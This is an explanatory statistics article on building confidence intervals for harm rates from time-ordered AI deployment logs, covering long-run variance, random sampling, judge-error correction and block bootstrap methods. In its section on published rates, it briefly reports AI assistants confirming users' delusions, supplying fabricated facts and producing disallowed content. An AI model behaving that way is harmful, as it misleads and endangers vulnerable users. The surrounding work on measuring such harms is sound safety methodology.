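# Confidence intervals for harm rates from serially dependent AI deployment logs: self-normalization and the block bootstrap

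## What is a harm rate, and why does the order of the log affect its error bars?

A harm rate is the proportion of an AI system's recorded outputs that a person, or more often another AI model, judges harmful. Companies estimate harm rates from deployment logs, the time-ordered records of what a system did with real users, and use them to compare models and report on safety. A rate estimated from a finite log has sampling error, which statisticians usually express as a confidence interval. The textbook interval assumes that the records are independent. Records in a log often aren't, and the interval then tends to be too narrow.

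Time-series statistics has two well-developed methods for handling serial dependence. The block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive records instead of single ones. Self-normalization divides the error of the estimate by a quantity computed from running averages, so the unknown scale of the error cancels. Nobody appears to have published a self-normalized interval for an AI deployment log, so the argument for using one relies on statistical theory, simulations and worked examples.

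### Rates that companies have published

The published numbers differ a good deal in what they count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI gave no intervals for these estimates and warned that they "may change materially". They measure distress among users rather than harm, since a distressed message can get a good answer. The unit still matters, because possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per user as per message.

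Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to counting harm. They ran classifiers over 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", which covers an AI confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300 in Anthropic's summary. This rate measures only the potential for distortion. The researchers also looked for signs within a conversation that the user had adopted the distorted belief or acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%.

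The most detailed figures for harmful outputs themselves come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used a grader model to label the final assistant turn in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Per 100,000 turns, they found 110.2 with disallowed sexual content, 63.4 with harassment and 3.7 with unsafe assistance on self-harm. The most common of their 20 categories was fabricated facts, at 322.3 per 100,000. Their charts show error bars of one standard error.

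### The interval for independent records

Number the records of a log from 1 to $n$ and let $X_t$ equal 1 if record $t$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. This is the harm indicator. The estimated harm rate is its mean,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t .$$

The target is the process rate $p$, the long-run probability of harm under the conditions that produced the log. It differs from the log rate, which is the share of harmful records in the collected log.

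A confidence interval is a method for computing a range of plausible values for $p$ from a log. Its coverage is how often, over repeated samples, that range contains the true value, and a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Statisticians can't determine coverage from a single log, so they derive it from theory or simulate thousands of logs from a process whose rate they know and count how many of the resulting intervals contain that rate.

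If the records are independent, the variance of one record, $p(1-p)$, settles everything. The standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The companies in effect used this method. Sharma and colleagues chose the Wilson score method, which works better for rates near zero but also assumes that records are independent. With 1.5 million records, the two methods give nearly the same result. For a rate of 0.048%, the plain formula gives 0.0445% to 0.0515%, which matches their published interval to within rounding. For the sexual-content rate of Williams and colleagues, the formula gives a standard error of about 4 per 100,000. (A bar of one standard error on each side is designed for 68% coverage, so it is about half as wide as a 95% interval.) Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also assume independence in *Can public chat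 data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, where they calculate that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one event whose true rate is 0.003%.

The formula uses only the number of records and the number of harmful ones, so shuffling the log doesn't change the interval. A log with 100 harmful records scattered over a month gets the same error bars as one with all 100 in a single afternoon, although the second is much weaker evidence about next month's harm rate.

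### What related records do to the variance

The variance of a mean is a sum over all pairs of records, $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_s\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}(X_s,X_t)$. Independence removes every pair except each record with itself. Without independence the other pairs stay in, and the quantity to keep track of is the autocovariance at lag $k$,

$$\gamma(k)=\mathrm{Cov}(X_t,X_{t+k})=P(X_t=1 \text{ and } X_{t+k}=1)-p^2 .$$

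For a harm indicator this has a concrete meaning: how much more often than chance two records $k$ places apart are both harmful. As the log grows, $n$ times the variance of $\hat p$ approaches

$$\sigma^2=\gamma(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma(k),$$

which is the long-run variance. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, writes it as a single sum over positive and negative lags, which comes to the same thing. The true standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The variance of one record, $\gamma(0)=p(1-p)$, is only the first term, and Shao (2010), in *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series*, rejects it as a scale factor for serially dependent data for this reason.

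The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\gamma(0)/\sigma^2$, is the number of independent records that would give the same precision. When harms cluster in the log, the covariances are positive and $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls below $n$. If a harmful output instead triggered a safeguard that made the next few records unusually safe, $n_{\text{eff}}$ could in principle exceed $n$, and the usual interval would then be too wide.

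For deployed chatbots, attraction seems more likely. In most of the groups of reality-distortion cases that Sharma and colleagues examined, the problem escalated during the conversation, so a log with one record per turn would show runs of harmful turns. Anthropic adds that the patterns most often involve individual users who repeatedly seek guidance on personal decisions. These repeat users would also link separate conversations, but the study looked at each conversation in isolation, so we can't tell from it how many people produced the roughly 720 conversations that make up the 0.048%.

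OpenAI's pairs of figures allow a similar check. If flagged messages were spread randomly across users, the share of users with at least one would be about the message rate times the average number of messages per user. Rates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages fit this pattern only if the average weekly user sends about seven messages. If the average were 20, flagged users would have sent nearly three flagged messages each, on average. The check is rough because the published rates are heavily rounded.

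People who build AI benchmarks already correct for a version of this. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals. It reports the ordinary standard error next to a clustered one, which adds the covariances between requests with the same origin. *evalci* (2026), a software library, resamples whole groups of related items, on the grounds that treating repeated samples as independent understates the true standard error. Both corrections require knowing which records belong together. In a log, records may be related through time with no boundary marking the group, as when a faulty update raises the harm rate for an hour across thousands of unconnected users. The long-run variance adds up covariances between records by their distance apart in the log, so it needs no group labels.

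### A worked example

Suppose a log has 10,000 records generated by a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability that the next record is harmful depends only on whether the current one is. The harm rate is 1%, and the correlation between neighbouring records is 0.6. The 0.6 makes the arithmetic easy and doesn't come from any real deployment.

These two numbers fix the whole process. After a harmful record the next one is harmful with probability $0.01+0.6\times0.99=0.604$. After a harmless record the probability is $0.01\times0.4=0.004$. The correlation at lag $k$ is $0.6^k$, so it runs 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, and the sum over all lags is $0.6/0.4=1.5$. Hence

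$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma(0)} = 1+2\times1.5=\frac{1+0.6}{1-0.6}=4 .$$

The long-run variance is four times what it would be if the records were independent, so the 10,000 records give only as much precision as 2,500 independent ones. The true standard error is 0.20 percentage points, but the usual formula gives 0.10. If the estimate is exactly 1%, the usual 95% interval is 0.80% to 1.20%, while the interval based on the correct standard error is 0.61% to 1.39%.

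The usual interval extends 1.96 times its computed standard error to each side of the estimate, which is only 0.98 times the true standard error. A normally distributed estimate falls within 0.98 true standard errors of its mean about 67% of the time, so the "95%" interval misses the process rate about one time in three instead of one in twenty.

On average, the log contains 100 harmful records, in about 40 bursts with a mean length of 2.5. These records provide as much evidence as 25 independent harms (1% of 2,500). This is fewer than the number of bursts because the bursts also vary in length, which adds noise.

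The same calculation for other correlations, still with 10,000 records and a normal approximation:

| Correlation between neighbours | Long-run variance ÷ independent variance | Effective sample size | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 6,667 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 4,286 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2,500 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1,111 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 526 | 35% |

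A longer log does not fix this. With ten million records, both standard errors shrink and the interval becomes much narrower, but the true standard error is still twice the other, so coverage stays at 67%.

### What has to hold for a correction to work

Any correction has to estimate the dependence from the log itself, which is usually the only one available. This requires two conditions. The first is stationarity, which means that the probabilities governing the series do not change over time. Harms in a stationary log can still come in bursts, as they do in the Markov chain above, where the rules that generate the bursts stay the same throughout.

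This condition is doubtful in real deployments. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for earlier GPT-5 models, the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and other adjustments during deployment confound the comparison. That caveat does not make the condition more plausible, since an update halfway through the log is itself a change in the process.

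The other condition is weak dependence, which means that the influence of one record on later ones fades fast enough for averages to behave almost as they do with independent data. At a minimum, the autocovariances must have a finite sum. If the correlation between records $k$ steps apart fell only like $1/\sqrt{k}$, the sum would grow without limit, so there would be no finite long-run variance to estimate, and the error of the mean would shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

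The two conditions matter because, in a suitably precise form, they imply the functional central limit theorem. The ordinary central limit theorem describes the error of $\hat p$ at the end of the log, which for large $n$ is roughly normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The functional version describes the running total of $X_t-p$ throughout the log. When this total is divided by $\sqrt n$ and plotted against the fraction of the log read so far, the plot behaves for large $n$ like Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, multiplied by $\sigma$, so a single unknown number sets the scale of the entire path. Shao explicitly assumes this behavior and that $\sigma$ is not zero.

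Shao also gives conditions that are sufficient for it in a stationary series. One concerns moments: for some $\beta>2$, the average of $|X_t-p|^{\beta}$ must be finite. In finance or insurance, where a single observation can be enormous, that can fail. A harm indicator only takes the values 0 and 1, so it holds automatically for every $\beta$. (It does not follow that the normal approximation is any good when a log contains only a handful of harms.)

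The remaining condition is that the sum of $\alpha_k^{1-2/\beta}$ over all $k$ is finite, where the $\alpha_k$ are the strong mixing coefficients. The coefficient $\alpha_k$ is the largest possible gap between the probability that two events both happen and the product of their separate probabilities, when one event depends only on the log up to some point and the other only on records at least $k$ places later. A harm rate requires checks on memory and stability but not on the size of the observations, because $\beta$ can be as large as we like for a harm indicator. This brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 1, so any decay like $k^{-a}$ with $a>1$ is enough. The Markov chain meets the condition because its coefficients shrink by a factor of 0.6 with each step.

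Even when all the assumptions hold, $\sigma^2$ is hard to estimate. With independent data, the variance can be estimated from $\hat p$ alone. Bühlmann points out that under dependence the variance involves infinitely many covariances, and that estimates of it generally converge more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. The sample autocovariances at all available lags always sum to exactly zero, so the analyst has to include only some of them. The number of lags included is the bandwidth. In the example, if the autocovariances were known exactly, stopping after lag 1 would give a variance ratio of 2.2 instead of 4, and stopping after lag 10 would give 3.98. But they have to be estimated, and at lag 10 a log of this kind contains on average only 1.6 pairs in which both records are harmful, compared with 1 if the records were independent.

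## Does labelling a random sample of the log remove the problem?

The long-run variance is very hard to estimate. One way to try to avoid estimating it is to label only a random sample of the log and apply the usual formula. Two randomly chosen records usually lie far apart, so bursts in the log should matter less. This solves the problem for the log rate, which describes only the records collected, but only partly solves it for the process rate, which describes the conditions that produced those records.

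### Estimating the log rate

Survey statisticians have a mature theory for this case, called design-based sampling. Montaquila and Kalton explain in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that it treats the recorded values as fixed and only the selection of records as random.

Suppose a log has $n$ records and an analyst draws $m$ of them so that every set of $m$ records is equally likely. Two neighbouring records are then no more likely to appear together than any other two, so bursts have no effect on the sampling error. In the account that O'Neill (2024) gives in *Unifying design-based and model-based sampling theory*, the analysis takes the values in the population as given but ignores their order. The variance of the sample mean around the log rate is

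$$\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\frac{S^2}{m},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the harm indicator across the log. There are no autocovariances in it. The factor in brackets shrinks as $m$ approaches $n$, and an analyst who labels every record without error has simply counted the harms. The log rate then has no sampling error at all.

The sample has to be random. Taking every thousandth record is easier to program, but Montaquila and Kalton point out that estimating the variance then requires a model assumption, which the analyst was trying to avoid. Sampling whole conversations is valid, but records from the same conversation tend to be alike. As a result, 1,000 records from 100 conversations usually give a less precise estimate than 1,000 records drawn separately, and the variance formula has to account for this.

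Random sampling may make some published intervals valid for the period they cover. If the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified were a random draw from that week's traffic, their interval correctly reflects the sampling error in that week's rate, but it may not be valid for the following week's.

### Estimating the process rate

The statistician W. Edwards Deming (1941) argued that a manufacturer that tested everything it made last month would still have only a sample of what the same machines would produce under the same conditions. His *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) generalized this into a distinction between enumerative studies, which are about the material at hand, and analytic studies, which are about the process behind it. Finding out what a shipload of ore is worth is enumerative, while choosing which variety of wheat to plant next is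 analytic. A 100% sample is enough to settle an enumerative question but not an analytic one.

A company that wants to know how many users received a harmful answer in March has an enumerative question. Comparing two models, or predicting April, is analytic, and these seem to be the more common reasons for publishing a harm rate. (Deming also warned that no statistical method can extrapolate to conditions outside those studied, so even a perfect interval for the process rate covers April only if April resembles March.)

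The error in estimating the process rate has two parts: the gap between the sample and the log, and the gap between the log and the process. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, add the variances of these two parts to get a single interval. They assume independent records, which makes the variance of the second part $\gamma(0)/n$. In a serially dependent log it is $\sigma^2/n$, with $\sigma^2$ the long-run variance. For a simple random sample the total is then approximately

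$$\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\frac{\gamma(0)}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}
=\frac{\gamma(0)}{m}\left[1+\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma(0)}-1\right)\frac{m}{n}\right].$$

The square bracket is the factor by which the usual formula understates the variance. It depends on the fraction of the log that the analyst labels. Take the invented Markov chain from the earlier example, with a harm rate of 1% and a long-run variance four times $\gamma(0)$, and let it run for a million records:

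| Records labelled | Standard error for the log rate (percentage points) | Standard error for the process rate (percentage points) | Coverage of the process rate by the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.020 | 67% |

With 1% of the log labelled, the usual interval is nearly right for both targets, but the standard error is five times as large as the full log would give. Labelling the second half-million records reduces the standard error for the process rate only from 0.022 to 0.020, and more labelling can't reduce it further because the whole log is then labelled.

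Labelling a small random sample from a big log solves the problem when the dependence comes in short bursts, but not when many records share the same influence. Suppose each day in a 30-day log has its own harm rate, and these rates vary independently around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. An analyst labels 30,000 records drawn at random from the month. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.057 points, but the true standard error for the process rate is 0.079 because the log contains only 30 draws of the daily rate. The usual 95% interval then has about 84% coverage, whether the log has ten million records or ten billion. Graubard and Korn (2002), in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*, found a related problem in surveys that sample clusters. The standard design-based variance can be far too small for inference about the process behind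 the population, even when the survey includes only a small fraction of individuals.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The most detailed public account of such a system comes from the image-sharing platform Pinterest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes daily measurements that have run for more than a year. They cover content shown on the platform, not the outputs of an AI system, but the statistical problem is much the same.

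The target is the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views and $Y_j$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this is $\sum_j C_jY_j/\sum_j C_j$. (A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so for a chatbot log every $C_j$ would be 1.) Violations are rare, and a uniform sample would waste most of its labels on harmless items. Pinterest therefore draws items with probability $p_j$ proportional to

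$$C_j\,(s_j+\epsilon),$$

where $s_j$ is a risk score from an existing safety model and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every item eligible. A language model then labels the sampled items. The risk score affects only the chance of selection, and the estimate undoes its effect by dividing by $p_j$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i},$$

with both sums over the $m$ sampled items. For the variance, Dobi and colleagues compute a residual $e_i=(C_iY_i-\hat\theta C_i)/p_i$ for each item and use

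$$\frac{V_e}{m\,\hat X^2},$$

where $V_e$ is the sample variance of the residuals and $\hat X$ is the average of $C_i/p_i$. The formula treats the draws as independent, which they are by construction if the system draws with replacement. Nothing in it refers to the order in which the views happened.

Weighting by risk raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4 in three policy areas. In a simulation, it narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

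Risk scores can also make an interval misleading. Wu and colleagues tested several score-guided methods on 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, nominal 95% intervals covered the true fraud rate 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. They suspect that confident mistakes by the scoring model contributed. It had given 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%, and a sample that misses such cases underestimates both the rate and its standard error. The intervals were for the rate in the fixed dataset, so serial dependence can't have caused the low coverage.

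With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect relative changes of 5.0% to 6.5% in a policy area's average prevalence, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power. For example, a rise from 0.100% to 0.105% would be a 5% relative change.

For alerts the company smooths its estimates with a seven-day average. If the daily errors were independent, the average would have one seventh of the variance of a single day. Dobi and colleagues note that real fluctuations are correlated, which multiplies the variance by

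$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(1-\frac{k}{7}\right)\rho_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between estimates $k$ days apart. The weight $1-k/7$ is there because a week contains only $7-k$ pairs of days at that distance. If the correlation were $0.5^k$ (an illustrative value, not Pinterest's), the factor would be about 2.4 and the standard error 1.56 times as large. A change between two adjacent weeks would have to be about 1.5 times as large to be detectable, slightly less than 1.56 because neighbouring weeks share some of their fluctuation. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for independent days as a best case and check detectable changes against historical data.

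Estimates from separate random draws are correlated, even though their sampling errors are not, because the mix of content and the labelling model's mistakes carry over from day to day. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas these two factors cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. The company needs the correction when it asks whether the underlying level has moved, but would not need it to estimate the average prevalence over those seven particular days with perfect labels.

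### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes correct labels. Let $r$ be the judge's recall, the share of harmful records it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless records it flags. If the process rate is $p$, the judge will flag records at the rate

$$q=rp+f(1-p).$$

At a true rate of 0.1%, a million records contain 1,000 harms. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 999 harmless records, so even with perfect recall about half of its detections are false. With 90% recall, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users have the same problem. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

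Solving the equation for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Confidence intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate. Corrected intervals that also allowed for uncertainty in $r$ and $f$ contained it close to 95% of the time.

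A block bootstrap or a self-normalized interval would not have helped, because both measure how much the flagged share varies around its own long-run value, $q$. Resampling blocks of wrong labels reproduces the errors, and running averages of those labels converge to $q$ rather than the harm rate. In the example with 90% recall, ten million records and a long-run variance four times its value under independence would give an interval of roughly 0.185% to 0.195%. This interval estimates $q$ precisely but excludes the true harm rate of 0.1%, and more data would only narrow it around $q$.

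The two corrections can work together. If the estimates of $q$, $r$ and $f$ are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)+p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)+(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(r-f)^2}.$$

Serial dependence in the log enters through $\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)$, so a dependence method should be applied to that term. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example with clustered data. To estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, it resampled 82 papers, keeping each paper's pairs together, redrew the judge's error rates from their estimated distributions, and applied the correction each time. It also had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on comparisons between two human reviewers, because the calibration set contained none.

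For rare harms, the last term in the numerator, $f$, needs the most labels to estimate. Suppose human reviewers check 10,000 harmless records and find that the judge flagged 10 of them. The estimate of $f$ is 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. With a true rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, this uncertainty alone gives a corrected interval of about 0.03% to 0.17%, however long the log is. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when, as a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate is 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 harmless records without finding a false positive to be confident that the false-positive rate is below that threshold.

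The error rates must also hold for the log the analyst applies them to. Pinterest draws its validation items from the same weighted design as the main sample, because a judge may do worse on widely viewed or risky content. Comparing two automated measures cannot replace this validation. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that a cheaper Pinterest measure's 95% interval contained the language-model estimate in 92% of about 300 audits, but they note that this comparison would not reveal labelling errors common to both.

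The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator $r-f$ is close to zero, which happens when a judge barely separates the two classes (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case in a deployed food-ordering agent. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The AI judge's notes often described such defects, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. With no true or false detections, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero.

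## How does a block bootstrap build an interval, and does it need a variance estimate?

Even with perfect labels, the analyst has to estimate the long-run variance $\sigma^2$ from the log. The block bootstrap does this by simulation. It assembles many artificial logs from pieces of the real one, computes the harm rate in each, and uses the spread of those rates to judge how far the real estimate could be from the process rate. The method is attractive because the analyst doesn't have to write down a variance formula, but for a harm rate the simulation still computes an estimate of the long-run variance, with the block length as its bandwidth.

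### From single records to blocks

People who evaluate AI models already use the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples one item at a time. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for failures linked to chatbots' long-term memory, resamples its prompts 1,000 times and recalculates the failure rate each time. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates form its 95% interval. The method keeps answers to the same prompt together but assumes that the prompts are independent.

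Resampling single records from a log destroys the dependence the analyst wants to measure, just as shuffling the log would. The textbook *Bootstrap Methods* gives a proof, based on work by Singh from 1981, that the resampled means then follow a normal distribution with variance $\gamma(0)$ instead of the correct $\sigma^2$, and more data doesn't fix this error. In the Markov chain example, this bootstrap would reproduce the usual interval and its 67% coverage.

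Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, proposed resampling blocks of consecutive records instead. Liu and Singh developed the same idea independently in a 1992 paper. For a harm rate, their moving block bootstrap works like this:

1. Choose a block length $b$ and list all $n-b+1$ overlapping blocks. The first contains records 1 to $b$, the second records 2 to $b+1$, and so on.
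2. Draw $n/b$ blocks at random, with replacement, and join them end to end. If $b$ doesn't divide $n$, draw one extra block and cut the result off at $n$ records.
3. Compute the harm rate $\hat p^*$ of this artificial log.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Subtract the average of all the $\hat p^*$ from each one. The results are simulated estimation errors. Find the value $d_1$ with 2.5% of them below it and the value $d_2$ with 2.5% above it.
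6. Report the interval from $\hat p-d_2$ to $\hat p-d_1$.

The last step looks backwards, but if estimates sometimes overshoot by $d_2$, then the process rate could be that far below the estimate. Romano and Wolf (2006), in *Improved Nonparametric Confidence Intervals in Time Series Regressions*, use the name "basic bootstrap" for intervals of this kind. (Analysts can also read the percentiles of $\hat p^*$ off directly, as *PersistBench* does. The width is the same, and the lower end can't fall below zero.)

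With 10,000 records and overlapping blocks of 50, there are 9,951 blocks to choose from, and each artificial log uses 200 of them. A burst of harms stays intact if it falls inside a block, but is cut if it crosses the block's edge, because the next block in the artificial log is drawn independently.

The first record belongs to only one block, while a record in the middle of the log belongs to 50, so the average of the artificial rates differs slightly from $\hat p$. Step 5 therefore subtracts that average instead of $\hat p$. The circular block bootstrap avoids this difference by joining the end of the log to its beginning, which puts every record in exactly $b$ blocks.

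The stationary bootstrap uses blocks of random length. It starts at a random record and, after each one, either continues to the next record or, with probability $1/b$, jumps to a new random place, so block lengths average $b$. Fixed blocks put a join after every 50th record of each artificial log, but the random jumps can fall anywhere, which makes the artificial logs stationary. Lahiri (1999), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Block Bootstrap Methods*, found that the variance estimates from the main versions have the same bias in large samples and differ only in their noise. He greatly overstated the noise for the stationary bootstrap, an error Nordman later found. *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009) gives the corrected value, which makes the variance of the stationary bootstrap's variance estimate 1.5 times that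 of the moving or circular version at the same average block length.

None of these versions can handle a log with very persistent dependence. *CovEsts* (2026), a paper on software for estimating autocovariances, warns that the block bootstrap may give inconsistent results for series with long memory. A block has to be long compared with the span of the dependence and short compared with the log, and no block length meets both conditions in such a series.

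Few applications of the block bootstrap come close to AI deployment. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a network attack detector that reads overlapping windows of 16 traffic records. Neighbouring verdicts share some of their input, so the paper uses block and cluster bootstrap intervals instead of binomial ones. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends a block bootstrap as a fallback for repeated queries to a chatbot, partly because each token in an answer depends on earlier ones. That reason is weak, because blocks are useful only if separate records are related, and dependence inside one answer doesn't link it to the next.

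### The variance estimate inside the simulation

For a harm rate, the only thing that matters about a block is how many harmful records it contains. Call this number $H_i$ for block $i$. The artificial rate $\hat p^*$ is the sum of $n/b$ independent draws from the $H_i$, divided by $n$. The variance of a sum of independent draws is the number of draws times the variance of one draw. So, apart from the small effect at the ends of the log, $n$ times the variance of $\hat p^*$ is

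$$\hat\sigma_b^2=\frac{1}{b}\times\text{the average over all blocks of }(H_i-b\hat p)^2 .$$

An analyst could calculate the bootstrap variance directly from a formula, in one pass through the log. The thousands of artificial logs only approximate it, because of simulation noise. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, write the formula in terms of block means. They note that it has appeared in many nearly identical versions under other names, including the Bartlett spectral density estimator of the 1940s and the "overlapping batch means" estimator of the 1980s.

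To see which covariances it uses, expand the square. Each $(H_i-b\hat p)^2$ is a sum of products $(X_s-\hat p)(X_t-\hat p)$ over all pairs of records in the block. A block has $b$ records and $b-k$ pairs that are $k$ places apart, and each of those pairs appears twice in the expansion. Averaging the products over all blocks gives the sample autocovariances $\hat\gamma(k)$, so

$$\hat\sigma_b^2\approx\hat\gamma(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{b-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{b}\right)\hat\gamma(k).$$

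This is an estimate of the long-run variance. The weights $1-k/b$ fall linearly from 1 at lag zero to 0 at lag $b$, forming a triangular window with bandwidth $b$. For the circular bootstrap, the equation is exact if the autocovariances also wrap from the end of the data to the start. For the moving block bootstrap, it holds in large samples, and Bühlmann gives a version that also covers more complicated statistics.

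The weights arise because each artificial log joins independently drawn blocks. Of the pairs of records $k$ places apart, a share $k/b$ straddles a join, and those pairs contribute no covariance on average. With blocks of 10 records, this applies to a tenth of neighbouring pairs and half of the pairs five places apart.

With the Markov chain's correlations of $0.6^k$, the expected estimate relative to $\gamma(0)$ is

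$$4-\frac{7.5\,(1-0.6^b)}{b},$$

apart from a small correction for using $\hat p$ instead of $p$. Blocks of 10 recover about 3.25 of the true factor of 4. If the estimate always took exactly this value, a nominal 95% interval would have about 92% coverage. Blocks of 50 recover about 3.85, for coverage near 94.6%. These figures ignore the noise in the estimate.

Blocks of 10 do much worse than adding up the exact autocovariances to lag 10, which gives 3.98, because the triangular window shrinks every covariance while a sharp cut-off leaves them at full strength. Most of the loss comes from the short lags, where the covariances are largest. But a sharp cut-off sometimes gives a negative estimate. The triangular window has the big advantage that its estimate is an average of squares, so it can't be negative.

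The basic block bootstrap does need a variance estimate, which it computes itself. Resampling also estimates the shape of the error distribution, such as a longer tail on one side, and handles statistics whose variance is hard to derive. The second advantage hardly matters for a harm rate, which is just a mean. Most of the interval's width comes from $\hat\sigma_b$, so $\hat p\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma_b/\sqrt n$ would give nearly the same interval when the log contains many harms.

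### Studentized intervals

An analyst can also studentize the bootstrap by dividing the estimation error by an estimate of its standard error. The basic method treats the spread of the artificial rates as if it were the true spread. The studentized method also simulates how much the estimated standard error varies from log to log.

It starts with an estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the square root of the long-run variance, calculated from the real log. Then, for each artificial log, the analyst computes

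$$T^*=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat p^*-\bar p^*)}{\sigma^*},$$

where $\bar p^*$ is the average of the artificial rates and $\sigma^*$ is a fresh estimate from that artificial log. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the values with 2.5% of the $T^*$ below and above them, the interval runs from $\hat p-t_2\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ to $\hat p-t_1\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. They take the place of the usual $-1.96$ and $1.96$.

The two variance estimates have different formulas. An artificial log consists of blocks drawn independently, so for $\sigma^*$ the analyst can treat the harm counts of its $n/b$ blocks as independent data:

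$$(\sigma^*)^2=\frac{1}{n/b}\sum_{j=1}^{n/b}\frac{(H_j^*-b\hat p^*)^2}{b}.$$

The real log has no such independent pieces, so the analyst has to compute $\hat\sigma$ by weighting the log's autocovariances and choosing a bandwidth, as they would without a bootstrap.

Götze and Künsch (1996), in *Second-order correctness of the blockwise bootstrap for stationary observations*, proved that the studentized block bootstrap is second-order correct, but only with an appropriate variance estimator. Second-order correct means that it also captures the leading correction to the normal approximation. According to Romano and Wolf's summary, the error in approximating the distribution is close to $n^{-3/4}$ if $\hat\sigma$ uses a sharp cut-off, and close to $n^{-2/3}$ if it uses a smooth window that can't give a negative variance estimate. The basic bootstrap and the normal approximation both have errors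 larger than $n^{-1/2}$. The triangular window is a poor choice for $\hat\sigma$ because its bias shrinks only in proportion to one over the bandwidth.

These rates apply to one-sided intervals. Romano and Wolf note that for two-sided intervals with 2.5% in each tail, the bootstrap converges no faster than the normal approximation. They recommend symmetric intervals, which use the 95th percentile of $|T^*|$ on both sides, and give a heuristic argument that these do better.

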